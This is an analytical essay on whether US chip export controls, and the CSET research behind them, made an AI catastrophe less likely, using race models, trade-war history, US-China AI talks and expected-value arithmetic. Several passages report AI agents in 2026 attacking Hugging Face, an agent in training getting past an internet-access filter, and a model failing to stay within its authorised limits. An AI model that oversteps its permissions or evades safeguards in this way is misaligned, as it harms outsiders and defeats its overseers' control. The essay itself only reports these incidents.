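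Knowing about capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. If each team knows only its own, the weak teams take the risks. A weak team seldom wins against many others, so adding teams can sometimes make the race safer. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close. This is the most dangerous case when enmity between teams is at its maximum, but at lower enmity it can be safer than each team knowing only its own capabilities.

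The AI race is fairly open because developers publish their test scores, but CSIS expects China to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses. It thinks the United States may discover major Chinese advances one to two years late. An American developer that believes this can't safely use up a seven-month lead, because it can't be sure the lead exists.

### A lead of three months and a lead of seven

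When two developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends only on the capability gap between them, *Δ*, and their enmity, *e*. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth at most that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore holds back as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, and the leader sets *s* to *Δ*/*e* or 1, whichever is lower.

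If a developer could save ten months by dropping every precaution, a three-month lead is a gap of 0.3. On that assumption, the table shows the probability that the leader's AI works without a disaster.

| Enmity | 3-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 93% | 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 100% |

These probabilities are far too extreme to be forecasts, but they illustrate how the benefit of a longer lead depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.75, four more months of lead raise the leader's safety from 40 to 93 per cent. At 0.4, a leader four months ahead can already take full precautions, so a longer lead adds no safety.

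Safety can fall even as the lead grows if the measures that lengthened the lead also made rivals more hostile. Going from three months to seven multiplies the lead by 2.3, so the leader ends up less safe if enmity grows by a larger factor. For example, if the controls raised enmity from 0.4 to 1, safety would fall from 75 to 70 per cent. On this model, supporters and critics of the controls disagree about whether the American lead or the enmity grew by the larger factor.

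The model also assumes that the leader gains nothing from speed except winning, so the leader uses its whole lead for safety. Real companies earn money by releasing AI systems sooner, and governments may want the largest lead they can get. At an enmity of 1, a leader that used only half of a seven-month lead for safety would reach 35 per cent, barely better than one that used all of a three-month lead.

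### Luck and laggards who gamble

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, adds luck to the model. The team with the higher score (capability minus safety) is now more likely, but not certain, to win. How much more likely depends on the "decisiveness" of the race, *m*. In a race between two states, a score advantage of 0.3 gives the leader a 57 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 82 per cent when it is 5 and 95 per cent when it is 10.

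Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because speed gained by cutting corners then has more effect on who wins. Including luck also changes the earlier result about information. Open knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, because a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens when the loser's AI can cause a disaster too. Each state then gains less from its own caution, so both take less care. This matters for the controls because the laggard is more reckless than the leader. In the original model, at an enmity of 0.75 and a seven-month lead, the leader's safety is 93 per cent and the laggard's is 23 per cent. The laggard's recklessness does no harm if it never finishes its AI, but a Chinese developer seven months behind would still finish.

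Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a longer lead can also make the laggard more dangerous. In their model, states learn about a risky technology over time and decide when to use it. If the laggard is very hostile and fairly capable, it takes the risk of using the technology before understanding it, and catching up lowers the shared risk. If it is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

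A simplified calculation shows why. It counts winning as 0, losing as −*e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster as −1, and it assumes the laggard is sure to lose unless it gambles. If gambling gives the laggard a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, it should gamble when enmity is above 0.4 (0.2 divided by 0.5). If it is so far behind that gambling gives it only a 5 per cent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, it should gamble only when enmity is above 0.8 (0.2 divided by 0.25). A laggard that has caught up has a chance of winning without gambling.

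Controls that work only partly could therefore be worse than either no controls or very strict ones. China in 2026 may be in this dangerous middle range, since its models are good enough to compete but clearly behind. Whether it is depends on how much the Chinese government minds losing, which nobody outside that government knows. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reducing enmity never increases the risk, whereas changing the size of the gap can raise or lower it.

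The size of the gap also affects whether rivals can agree not to race. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, studies pacts in which the trailing side gives up one kind of technology and the leading side shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap.

### A lead over China and a lead over the company next door

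All these models treat each competitor as one decision-maker. But the United States has several companies at or near the frontier, and export controls don't put any of them further ahead of the others. If anything, the controls speed up several of them by leaving more chips for American buyers.

If the two-developer example is extended to several rivals, the leader can be only as safe as its most threatening rival allows, so its safety depends on the lowest value of *Δ*/*e* among them. Suppose Chinese developers have an enmity of 1 towards the leader, and another American company is one month behind with an enmity of 0.25. If the controls push the Chinese developers from three months behind to seven, the leader's safety rises from 30 per cent to 40 rather than 70, because the American rival now sets the limit. If the American rival's enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 20 per cent with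 or without the controls.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. That competitor could be American, so Anthropic might lack such a lead even if China were far behind.

A lead over China can still help if American companies slow down together, under a law or an agreement that binds all of them. Without a lead, opponents of such a law can argue that China would overtake any company that obeyed it. The lead therefore helps mainly by making a joint slowdown possible, and it is worth little if neither the companies nor the government wants to use it that way.

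### What leaders did with their time

Two earlier arms races suggest that a lead doesn't automatically make a country careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg's history of American nuclear planning, note that the scientists building the first atomic bomb kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In the late 1950s, the United States rushed to build long-range missiles because its Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but by 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

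AI companies' conduct in 2026 is more encouraging, though hard to interpret. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training that uses rewards) of some of its latest models. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

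On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

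Frontier developers do sometimes pause, even when they have close rivals. OpenAI had one in Anthropic, which released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, two days after the September incident at OpenAI. But such pauses also weaken the case for the controls, because if OpenAI will pause despite a close American rival, it may not need a seven-month lead over China to do so. A company whose agents have attacked outsiders also has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever China is doing.

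The early pauses were also short. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run. The later pause and the shelved release could reduce the lead more, but a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it in its own research.

In his September essay, Amodei asks for "an extra year or two". The current seven-month lead is too short for that, since a 12-month stop would turn it into a five-month deficit. The controls may have added four months to the lead, which would cover a third of a one-year slowdown. The rest would have to come from much tighter controls or from China slowing down too.

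A slowdown also needs a government willing to permit it, and preferably to enforce it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government would want to. They report that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would do what humans intend. In early 2025 its cost-cutting department set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees, a group that included most federal employees working on AI.

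So far, leading in AI hasn't made Washington willing to slow down, even though President Trump says the lead exists ("we are leading China, and all others"). In September 2026 he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios, and later that month he vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and doesn't require anyone to slow down. A later government might behave differently, and this one might be even less cautious if China had caught up.

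### How soon very powerful AI arrives

Seven months added to the American lead in 2026 help with dangerous AI in 2035 only if the United States is still ahead then. If the danger arrives by 2028, nearly all of the benefit has to come from the chip controls, though CSIS doubts that they can keep China from the frontier before a single model requires millions of chips. If the danger arrives in the 2030s, the controls on chipmaking tools will have had time to work, but so will China's efforts to replace those tools.

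*If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes the timing of superintelligence the central question. It draws on a January 2026 essay by Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or "plateau for an extended period". If it accelerates, a rival could not quickly copy the leader, and Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as officials can enforce them.

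The Brookings article, published in February, argued that a plateau was more likely. It said that making models larger had "hit a wall" and was bringing only modest gains on selected tests, and that future progress would come from useful applications. If so, strict controls would make American companies lose the high end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese chips. The article cites GLM-5, which Zhipu built entirely on Chinese chips and which has coding abilities similar to those of the leading American products. It also notes that the H200 policy limits exports to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

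Results from the following months don't fit a plateau. In March 2026 the best models scored about 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since late 2024. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that Claude leads, under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, though it used its own models for the ratings.

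But steady progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is close. The Epoch index has kept rising at roughly its earlier rate, without stalling or suddenly accelerating. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century, though the institute thinks its experts underestimate progress. Test scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from extra computing power, which is the part chip controls affect. The later results therefore undermine the article's evidence for a plateau much more than its conclusion that superintelligence isn't imminent.

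The article also considers a blockade's effect on American advantage, which can differ from its effect on safety. It argues that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close, because American firms would get there first and give the country a permanent, decisive advantage. The prospect of such an advantage also gives both sides the strongest reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as researchers grow surer of how to finish. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government was spending heavily to speed up the work. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress could have the same effect as reduced uncertainty, so the belief that superintelligence is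 near may raise the danger even if it is wrong.

If superintelligence is near, a lead is worth more, but leaders are under more pressure not to use it for safety. If superintelligence is far off, safety researchers have more time with or without the controls, and the case for chip controls weakens. The case for controls on chipmaking tools doesn't weaken in the same way, because those controls take years to have any effect. A funder who expects superintelligence to be far off could therefore accept the Brookings argument about selling chips and still value CSET's early work on tools.

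### Evidence that a lead had gone into safety

The clearest evidence that a longer lead makes AI safer would be a developer delaying a model it could have trained or released, with a record showing that it did so because its rivals were far enough behind. The developer would also have to give something up by waiting. If American developers use their lead for safety, the gap with China should shrink while they wait, even if Chinese progress doesn't speed up. Supporters of the controls usually treat a shrinking gap as failure, but they would need to know why it shrank before concluding that.

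The extra time would also have to make the models safer. It would be convincing evidence if a model failed a test for dangerous behaviour, its developer spent months fixing it, and it then passed new tests run by outsiders. If the developer instead used those months to build a stronger model with the same fault, the lead would not have improved safety. Partial improvements may also lead a country to use a technology sooner because it seems a little safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this can cancel out the benefit of making a technology safer, or even increase the overall risk.

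It would be harder to show that the lead over China caused a delay. Researchers could compare how long American developers delay when Chinese models are close behind and when they are far behind, controlling for how close other American developers are. Minutes of the meetings where companies make these decisions would be better evidence, particularly if they showed a company rejecting a delay for fear of China and accepting one after the gap grew. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, and those evaluators could record such decisions if the companies allowed it.

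OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case so far to a company using a lead for safety, because OpenAI held the model back over a fault it had found. It would count as one if OpenAI fixed the fault before building anything more capable, and if its records showed that it would have released the model had a Chinese rival caught up.

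## Effects on retaliation, cooperation and the danger of war

Critics worry that the controls could have convinced Beijing that AI determines national power, driven it to make its own chips, used up American bargaining power, harmed cooperation and made a war over Taiwan less damaging for China. Four years of Chinese plans, trade measures and summits provide some evidence on most of these claims.

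### Chinese plans and spending before and after the first rule

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. Its 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and materials by 2025. In July 2017 the State Council set a goal for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the five-year plan of March 2021 listed AI and integrated circuits as priorities.

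The government's main chip fund, the Big Fund, allows a rough comparison. It raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in May 2024. The second round was 47 per cent larger than the first. At the same growth rate, the third would have raised 300 billion yuan, so it exceeded that trend by 44 billion yuan, or about $6 billion. Two rounds are too few to establish a reliable trend, though, and the second came a year after Washington cut off Fujian Jinhua, so it may itself have been a response to American restrictions.

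Chinese purchases of chipmaking machines were also growing before the rule. According to SEMI, the industry's trade association, they more than doubled from $13.5 billion in 2019 to $29.6 billion in 2021. They dipped to $28.3 billion in 2022, then grew by three quarters to $49.6 billion in 2024, while some buyers were stockpiling machines for fear of further controls.

China's official language became more urgent. In October 2025 the Communist Party's guidelines for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Chinese spending on AI rose too, and in February 2025 Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years. But AI spending rose elsewhere too after ChatGPT's release. China's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum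 define racing as a country making it its aim to reach AGI first, and the plan doesn't set that aim.

According to a study of Biden's China policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, Biden's Treasury Department had predicted that China would respond by making its own chips. Research by CSET and the NSCAI suggested otherwise, the study adds, because China lacked the expertise to build chipmaking machines. The Treasury seems to have been right that China would try, and the researchers seem to have been right that it would be difficult.

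The best evidence for the Treasury's view is that Beijing has turned down American chips. In July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to let the H20 back in, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking features and hidden access. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports that by November Beijing had barred its biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was effectively zero, down from 95 per cent a few years before. Sales partly recovered when the H200 became available. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that in November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of a "paucity of orders" for it, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. He thought those efforts were probably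 many years behind.

The record therefore supports the claim that the controls pushed China towards self-sufficiency, although they added to a programme already under way. The claim that the controls convinced Beijing to race for the most powerful AI is untested, because nobody can separate their effect from ChatGPT's. Beijing's refusals of chips count somewhat against this second claim, since a government that cared above all about reaching AGI first would take every good chip it could get.

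The tracking dispute also matters for arms control, because Belfield's scheme would use features in the chips to check that countries keep their promises. If Chinese officials already suspect that American chips are used to spy on them, it will be harder to persuade them to accept the scheme, and chips that Chinese companies design themselves may lack these features.

### Minerals in return for chips

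China at first responded mildly to the October 2022 rule. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December and did little else for some months. Its later measures were much stronger, and most came soon after a new restriction from the United States or an ally.

| Measure by the United States or an ally | Chinese measure that followed |
|---|---|
| First chip rule, 7 October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization, 12 December 2022 |
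| Dutch controls on chipmaking tools, 30 June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, announced 3 July and in force from 1 August 2023 |
| Controls on memory and tools, 2 December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, 3 December 2024 |
| Global tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 |
| Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls, 9 October 2025 |

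Gallium is used in power electronics and radio chips, and China produced 99 per cent of the world's supply in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. Rare earths are used in the strong magnets in motors and weapons. Not all of this retaliation was about chips, since China introduced the rare-earth licences of April 2025 in response to tariffs, and it had already restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. But the December 2024 ban came a day after the American rule, which leaves little doubt that it was a response to it. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says that most observers took the ban as retaliation for Biden's chip controls.

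China's October 2025 measures borrowed from US law, which reaches foreign goods with enough American content. They covered goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. The US had just announced the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended US controls to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, both governments paused their new rules. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) calls China's part of the deal tactical and notes that controls could return.

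China has kept its side of the pause through short extensions. It has now suspended the October 2025 rules until 10 January 2027, and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* links that extension to talks on a lasting trade deal. It has suspended the December 2024 ban until 27 January. Beijing granted the second extension on 24 November 2026, eight days after the new American rule on remote access, although its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist, Alicia Garcia Herrero, who warned that new mineral controls would destroy the truce.

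Retaliation of this kind harms manufacturers but doesn't by itself make an AI catastrophe much more likely. It matters more as evidence about bargaining. In 2025 China still wanted relief from American controls and supplied minerals in exchange for some of it, which contradicts critics who thought that the United States had used up its leverage in October 2022. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the resumption of H20 sales to China was part of the same negotiation over magnets.

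The United States got minerals for its concessions, however, and asked for nothing on AI safety. Nobody offered China chips in 2022 in exchange for inspections or limits on training, so it is unknown whether China would have accepted. Such an offer would be less attractive now. Chinese companies have been slow to order the H200 even when Washington allows it, and American policy has changed so often that a promise of supply would be hard to believe. Chatham House similarly complains that allies can't plan their industries around rules that Washington keeps rewriting.

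### Talks that went ahead and talks that stopped

The US and Chinese governments had almost no official dialogue on AI risk before the first rule in 2022, and most of what they have agreed on came later. If the controls had blocked cooperation on AI, talks should have dwindled after that rule and again each time Washington tightened the controls.

| Date | Contact on AI | Chip policy around that time |
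|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain | Two weeks after the United States tightened the first rule |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI | Four weeks after the same change |
| 14 May 2024 | First government talks, in Geneva | Controls in force |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | 16 days before the December 2024 rule |
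| September 2026 | First dialogue within trade talks, then a plan for an incident channel | Licensed H200 sales allowed |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on human control of military AI, according to Bessent | Three days after the remote-access rule came out |

Tarun Chhabra, who had helped to design the controls, jointly led the American delegation in Geneva. The Chinese delegation used the meeting to protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office. The controls and Chhabra's role in them did not stop China from attending, but the protests took up time that the two sides could have spent on safety.

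Disputes over Taiwan did more to stop talks than the chip controls did. In August 2022, two months before the chip rule, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change and drug control because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to the island.

Carnegie's account of the military channels supports this reading. It does not mention the chip controls among its explanations for the breakdown, and most of the channels had already broken down during the pandemic. Chinese officials argued that better crisis communication would embolden the United States to act more aggressively, and that Washington should reduce the danger by withdrawing its forces from the region. Li Shangfu, who became China's defence minister in 2023, refused to meet his American counterpart while under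 US sanctions. Carnegie also suggests that Chinese officers feared looking weak if their diplomacy failed. Military contacts resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, a month after Washington tightened the rule.

Carnegie bases its study on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, and it thanks Chhabra, Chris McGuire and Jake Sullivan for their help. These people have reasons to deny that their policy damaged diplomacy. The study warns that some interviewees may have described their own actions too favorably, and it doesn't try to explain Chinese decisions from China's perspective. But it also helps the critics by reporting that AI safety entered the administration's talks with China only late. Washington therefore restricted the chips well before it had seriously raised the danger that worried CSET's funder.

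Scientific cooperation also narrowed. In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. American distrust of Chinese technology policy probably led to both this restriction and the chip controls, and it is hard to say that one caused the other.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held an AI dialogue as part of their September 2026 trade consultations. It was the first under that arrangement, though they had held earlier talks in Geneva. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements, in which the White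 House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council said it would take place in November.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) suggested topics for it. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December.

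The US-China agreements on AI so far are thin. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the incident channel would need laws in both countries requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a threshold for telling the other government. The understanding on human control of military AI does not appear in any written statement from the summit, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) points out that the Chinese summary mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

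The two governments agreed to the dialogue during a period of looser chip sales, which makes it harder to credit the controls. The agreement also came two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave both governments a new reason to want a way of reporting accidents. Supporters of the controls might still credit them, since a country short of chips has more reason to talk. This is somewhat plausible because the officials who discuss AI risk also bargain over chips and minerals. McGuire argues that talks are difficult because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, a longer American lead would make talks easier, but this is untested because the lead has not been much longer at any point since 2022.

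The controls therefore did not stop the two governments from talking about AI, but whether they prevented a deeper agreement is untested. The timing of the talks fits the view that the controls neither blocked nor caused them, and that summits, Taiwan and AI accidents mattered more.

### What China would lose in an attack on Taiwan

The controls weakened Taiwan's "silicon shield", the protection it gets from China's need for its chips. The effect looks small compared with the other costs of a war. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that war would reduce China's output by 16.7 per cent in its first year, or about $3 trillion. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the Chinese market for AI chips at around $50 billion a year. If China would have bought that much from Taiwan's factories without the controls, and losing the chips would have cost it three times their price,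 then the controls reduced the cost of an attack by $150 billion, or about 5 per cent.

China also still depends on foreign factories for ordinary chips. Its customs data show chip imports of $385 billion in 2024, several times Huang's estimate for AI chips.

The danger of war may come more from the harm an attack on Taiwan would do to the United States. Stopping Taiwan's factories would hurt the future chip supply of the leading country most, so China has more to gain from stopping them if it is far behind in compute. By one of Epoch AI's estimates, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and 10 per cent is in China, a ratio of about seven to one. If the United States had 57 per cent and China 25, the ratio would be a little over two to one, and China would have less to gain. But American companies would keep the chips they already had, and TSMC now makes some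 advanced chips in Arizona, so any advantage to China from an attack might take years to appear.

### Delaying the moment of overtaking

Other theories of war suggest that the controls could reduce the danger. *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler, 1980) compared the national output of pairs of rival great powers over periods of about twenty years between 1860 and 1975. War broke out in 5 of the 10 cases where a challenger was overtaking the leader, and in none of the other 10. If this pattern applies to the United States and China, a policy that delays China's overtaking the United States also delays the most dangerous period.

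Ten cases is a small sample, and it includes the two world wars, in which the same countries appear more than once. The theory is about the size of whole economies, and delaying China's AI models by about four months would hardly change when its economy overtakes America's. The effect could be larger if AI soon drives economic and military power, as Amodei expects.

A delay can also have the opposite effect. A government that expects to grow stronger has a reason to wait, but if the controls persuaded Chinese leaders that their country would never catch up, they might decide to attack while they still could. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, seemed to have this fear in mind in December 2026 when he denied that Washington was "pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

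### What studies of trade and conflict find

Most research on whether trade prevents war compares thousands of pairs of countries year by year. It usually measures militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force, because wars are too rare to analyse well. *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (Oneal and Russett, 1997) covered 1950 to 1985 and found fewer disputes between countries whose trade was large relative to their economies. *Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri, 1996) covered 1870 to 1938 and found fewer disputes between moderately interdependent countries but more between very heavily interdependent ones. The findings differ partly because Barbieri measured a pair's trade as a share of each country's total trade, rather than relative to the size of their economies.

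Countries also trade less when they expect to fight, which makes trade seem to prevent more conflict than it does. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny (2004) tried to correct for this in *Trade Still Follows the Flag* by estimating the effects of trade on conflict and of conflict on trade together. They found that conflict reduces trade but that trade does not reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* that the earlier study had not properly allowed for countries' size and distance. When they included these, they found that trade did reduce conflict.

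*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) found, using data from 1950 to 2000, that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, while trade with the rest of the world made it more likely, because a country with other partners loses less by fighting one of them. By the same logic, controls that lead China to replace Taiwanese chips with its own should weaken trade's restraint on war over Taiwan. But these studies measure total trade, of which AI chips are a small part. Trade in goods between the United States and China reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022, the year the controls began.

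Copeland (2015) gives the critics more support. *Economic Interdependence and War* uses case studies of great powers from 1790 to 1991 to argue that expectations about future trade affect the risk of war more than the current volume of trade does. A dependent country stays peaceful while it expects to keep buying what it needs, and becomes dangerous when it expects to lose access. His best-known case is Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a few months after the United States cut off its oil. A ban on a narrow class of chips could have a similar effect if Chinese leaders saw it as the start of a wider blockade. The comparison is loose, however, because Japan's navy could not have operated for long without imported oil, whereas China's economy and army mostly run on chips that China can still buy or make.

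Military contacts show no sign that the chip dispute has brought war closer. According to The Korea Times, American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, the same week the remote-access rule took effect, to discuss how to avoid unsafe encounters at sea. The two militaries are also working on an agreement to prevent accidents, although disagreements within the American government have slowed it.

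Whether the controls make a war over Taiwan more or less likely remains untested, and the lack of a war since 2022 barely helps to settle it. Even if the controls had raised the yearly chance of war by half, from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, the chance of four years of peace would have fallen only from 96 per cent to 94 per cent.

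## A worked estimate in which the value can be negative

The evidence on Chinese delay, American caution and Chinese retaliation isn't enough to estimate the controls' effect on catastrophic risk without also using judgement. All the inputs below are illustrative, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose the controls have one of three effects.

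| Outcome | Probability | Cut in risk (basis points) | Probability × cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controls help | 55% | 30 | 16.5 |
| No effect | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| The controls harm | 25% | −40 | −10 |
| Mean | | | 6.5 |

If the risk without the controls were 10 per cent (1,000 basis points), a cut of 30 basis points would remove 3 per cent of it. That is a modest effect for a policy that may have delayed China's best models by about four months.

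The mean effect of the controls is a cut of 6.5 basis points in the risk of catastrophe, but the standard deviation is about 29 basis points. There is a one-in-four chance that the controls made catastrophe more likely.

If the research caused a fifth of the controls' effect, its expected value is 0.2 × 6.5, or 1.3 basis points. A fifth is near the high end of what the record supports. A tenth would give 0.65 basis points.

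### Dividing by the cost

The three grants to CSET came to $101.92 million. If a tenth of that paid for the work on chips, the research cost about $10.2 million, or roughly $7.8 million per basis point.

The tenth is a guess, because Open Philanthropy lists only totals for the whole centre. It could be too high, because the key researchers had left for the White House by 2021, and CSET received or spent most of the money after that. If CSET spent the first grant evenly over its five years, it had used only about $22 million by the end of 2020, and a tenth of that is $2.2 million. But the tenth could also be far too low. The causal share includes what CSET's former staff did in government, and they got the chance to work there through the centre's reputation and contacts as well as its chip papers, so the relevant cost might be most of the budget.

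The cost per basis point could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but this hardly affects whether the grants were worth making. Even if the full $102 million counts, the research has to cut the risk by only about a fortieth of a basis point to match health charities, which is far less than 1.3 basis points.

Dividing by cost also gives odd results when the value is negative. Research that adds 1.5 basis points of risk scores −0.15 basis points per million dollars if it cost $10.2 million, and −0.015 if it cost $102 million, so spending ten times as much makes the same harm look ten times smaller. It is safer to subtract the cost from the value, measuring the cost as the good the money could have done elsewhere.

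### How far the chance of harm can rise

Keep the chance of no effect at 20 per cent and let *h* be the chance of harm. The mean is then

30 × (0.8 − *h*) − 40 × *h* = 24 − 70*h*

Each percentage point moved from help to harm lowers the mean by 0.7 basis points, and the mean reaches zero when *h* is about 34 per cent. Someone who starts at 25 per cent would change their mind about the policy after raising *h* by only about nine points.

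For a person who thinks anything from 15 to 45 per cent is consistent with the evidence, the mean ranges from +13.5 to −7.5 basis points. With a causal share of a fifth, the value of the research ranges from +2.7 to −1.5 basis points.

### A share that depends on the outcome

So far, the research has had the same causal share in every outcome. Suppose instead that it caused a tenth of the effect if the controls help and three tenths if they harm. Its value is then

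0.55 × 0.1 × 30 − 0.25 × 0.3 × 40 = 1.65 − 3 = −1.35

The research now raises the risk in expectation, although the policy still lowers it. Averaging the share and the effect separately would hide this. If the share is 0.2 when the controls have no effect, its average across all three outcomes is 0.17, and multiplying that by 6.5 gives +1.1. The error comes from ignoring the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together:

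mean of (share × effect) = mean share × mean effect + covariance

There are reasons to expect such a link. If the United States and China were already committed to a contest over AI in 2022, officials would probably have written similar rules without the research, and the rules would have provoked little that was not going to happen anyway. The research's causal share would then be low, and the controls would be more likely to help. If the contest was still avoidable, the research and the provocation would both have mattered more.

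With these probabilities and sizes, the research is harmful on balance if the share of the controls it caused is more than 1.65 times as large when they harm as when they help. On the best guesses from the record, the grants may have caused about 13 per cent of the chip controls and 8 per cent of the tool controls, a ratio of about 1.63. If all the benefit comes from the tool controls and all the harm from the chip controls, the research cuts the risk by 1.32 basis points and adds 1.30, a net cut of 0.02, compared with 6.5 for the policy as a whole.

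The researchers' share could instead be larger where the controls help, if their main contribution was to make the rules well targeted. If their share were three tenths where the controls help and one tenth where they harm, the research would be worth almost 4 basis points.

### Finding out first

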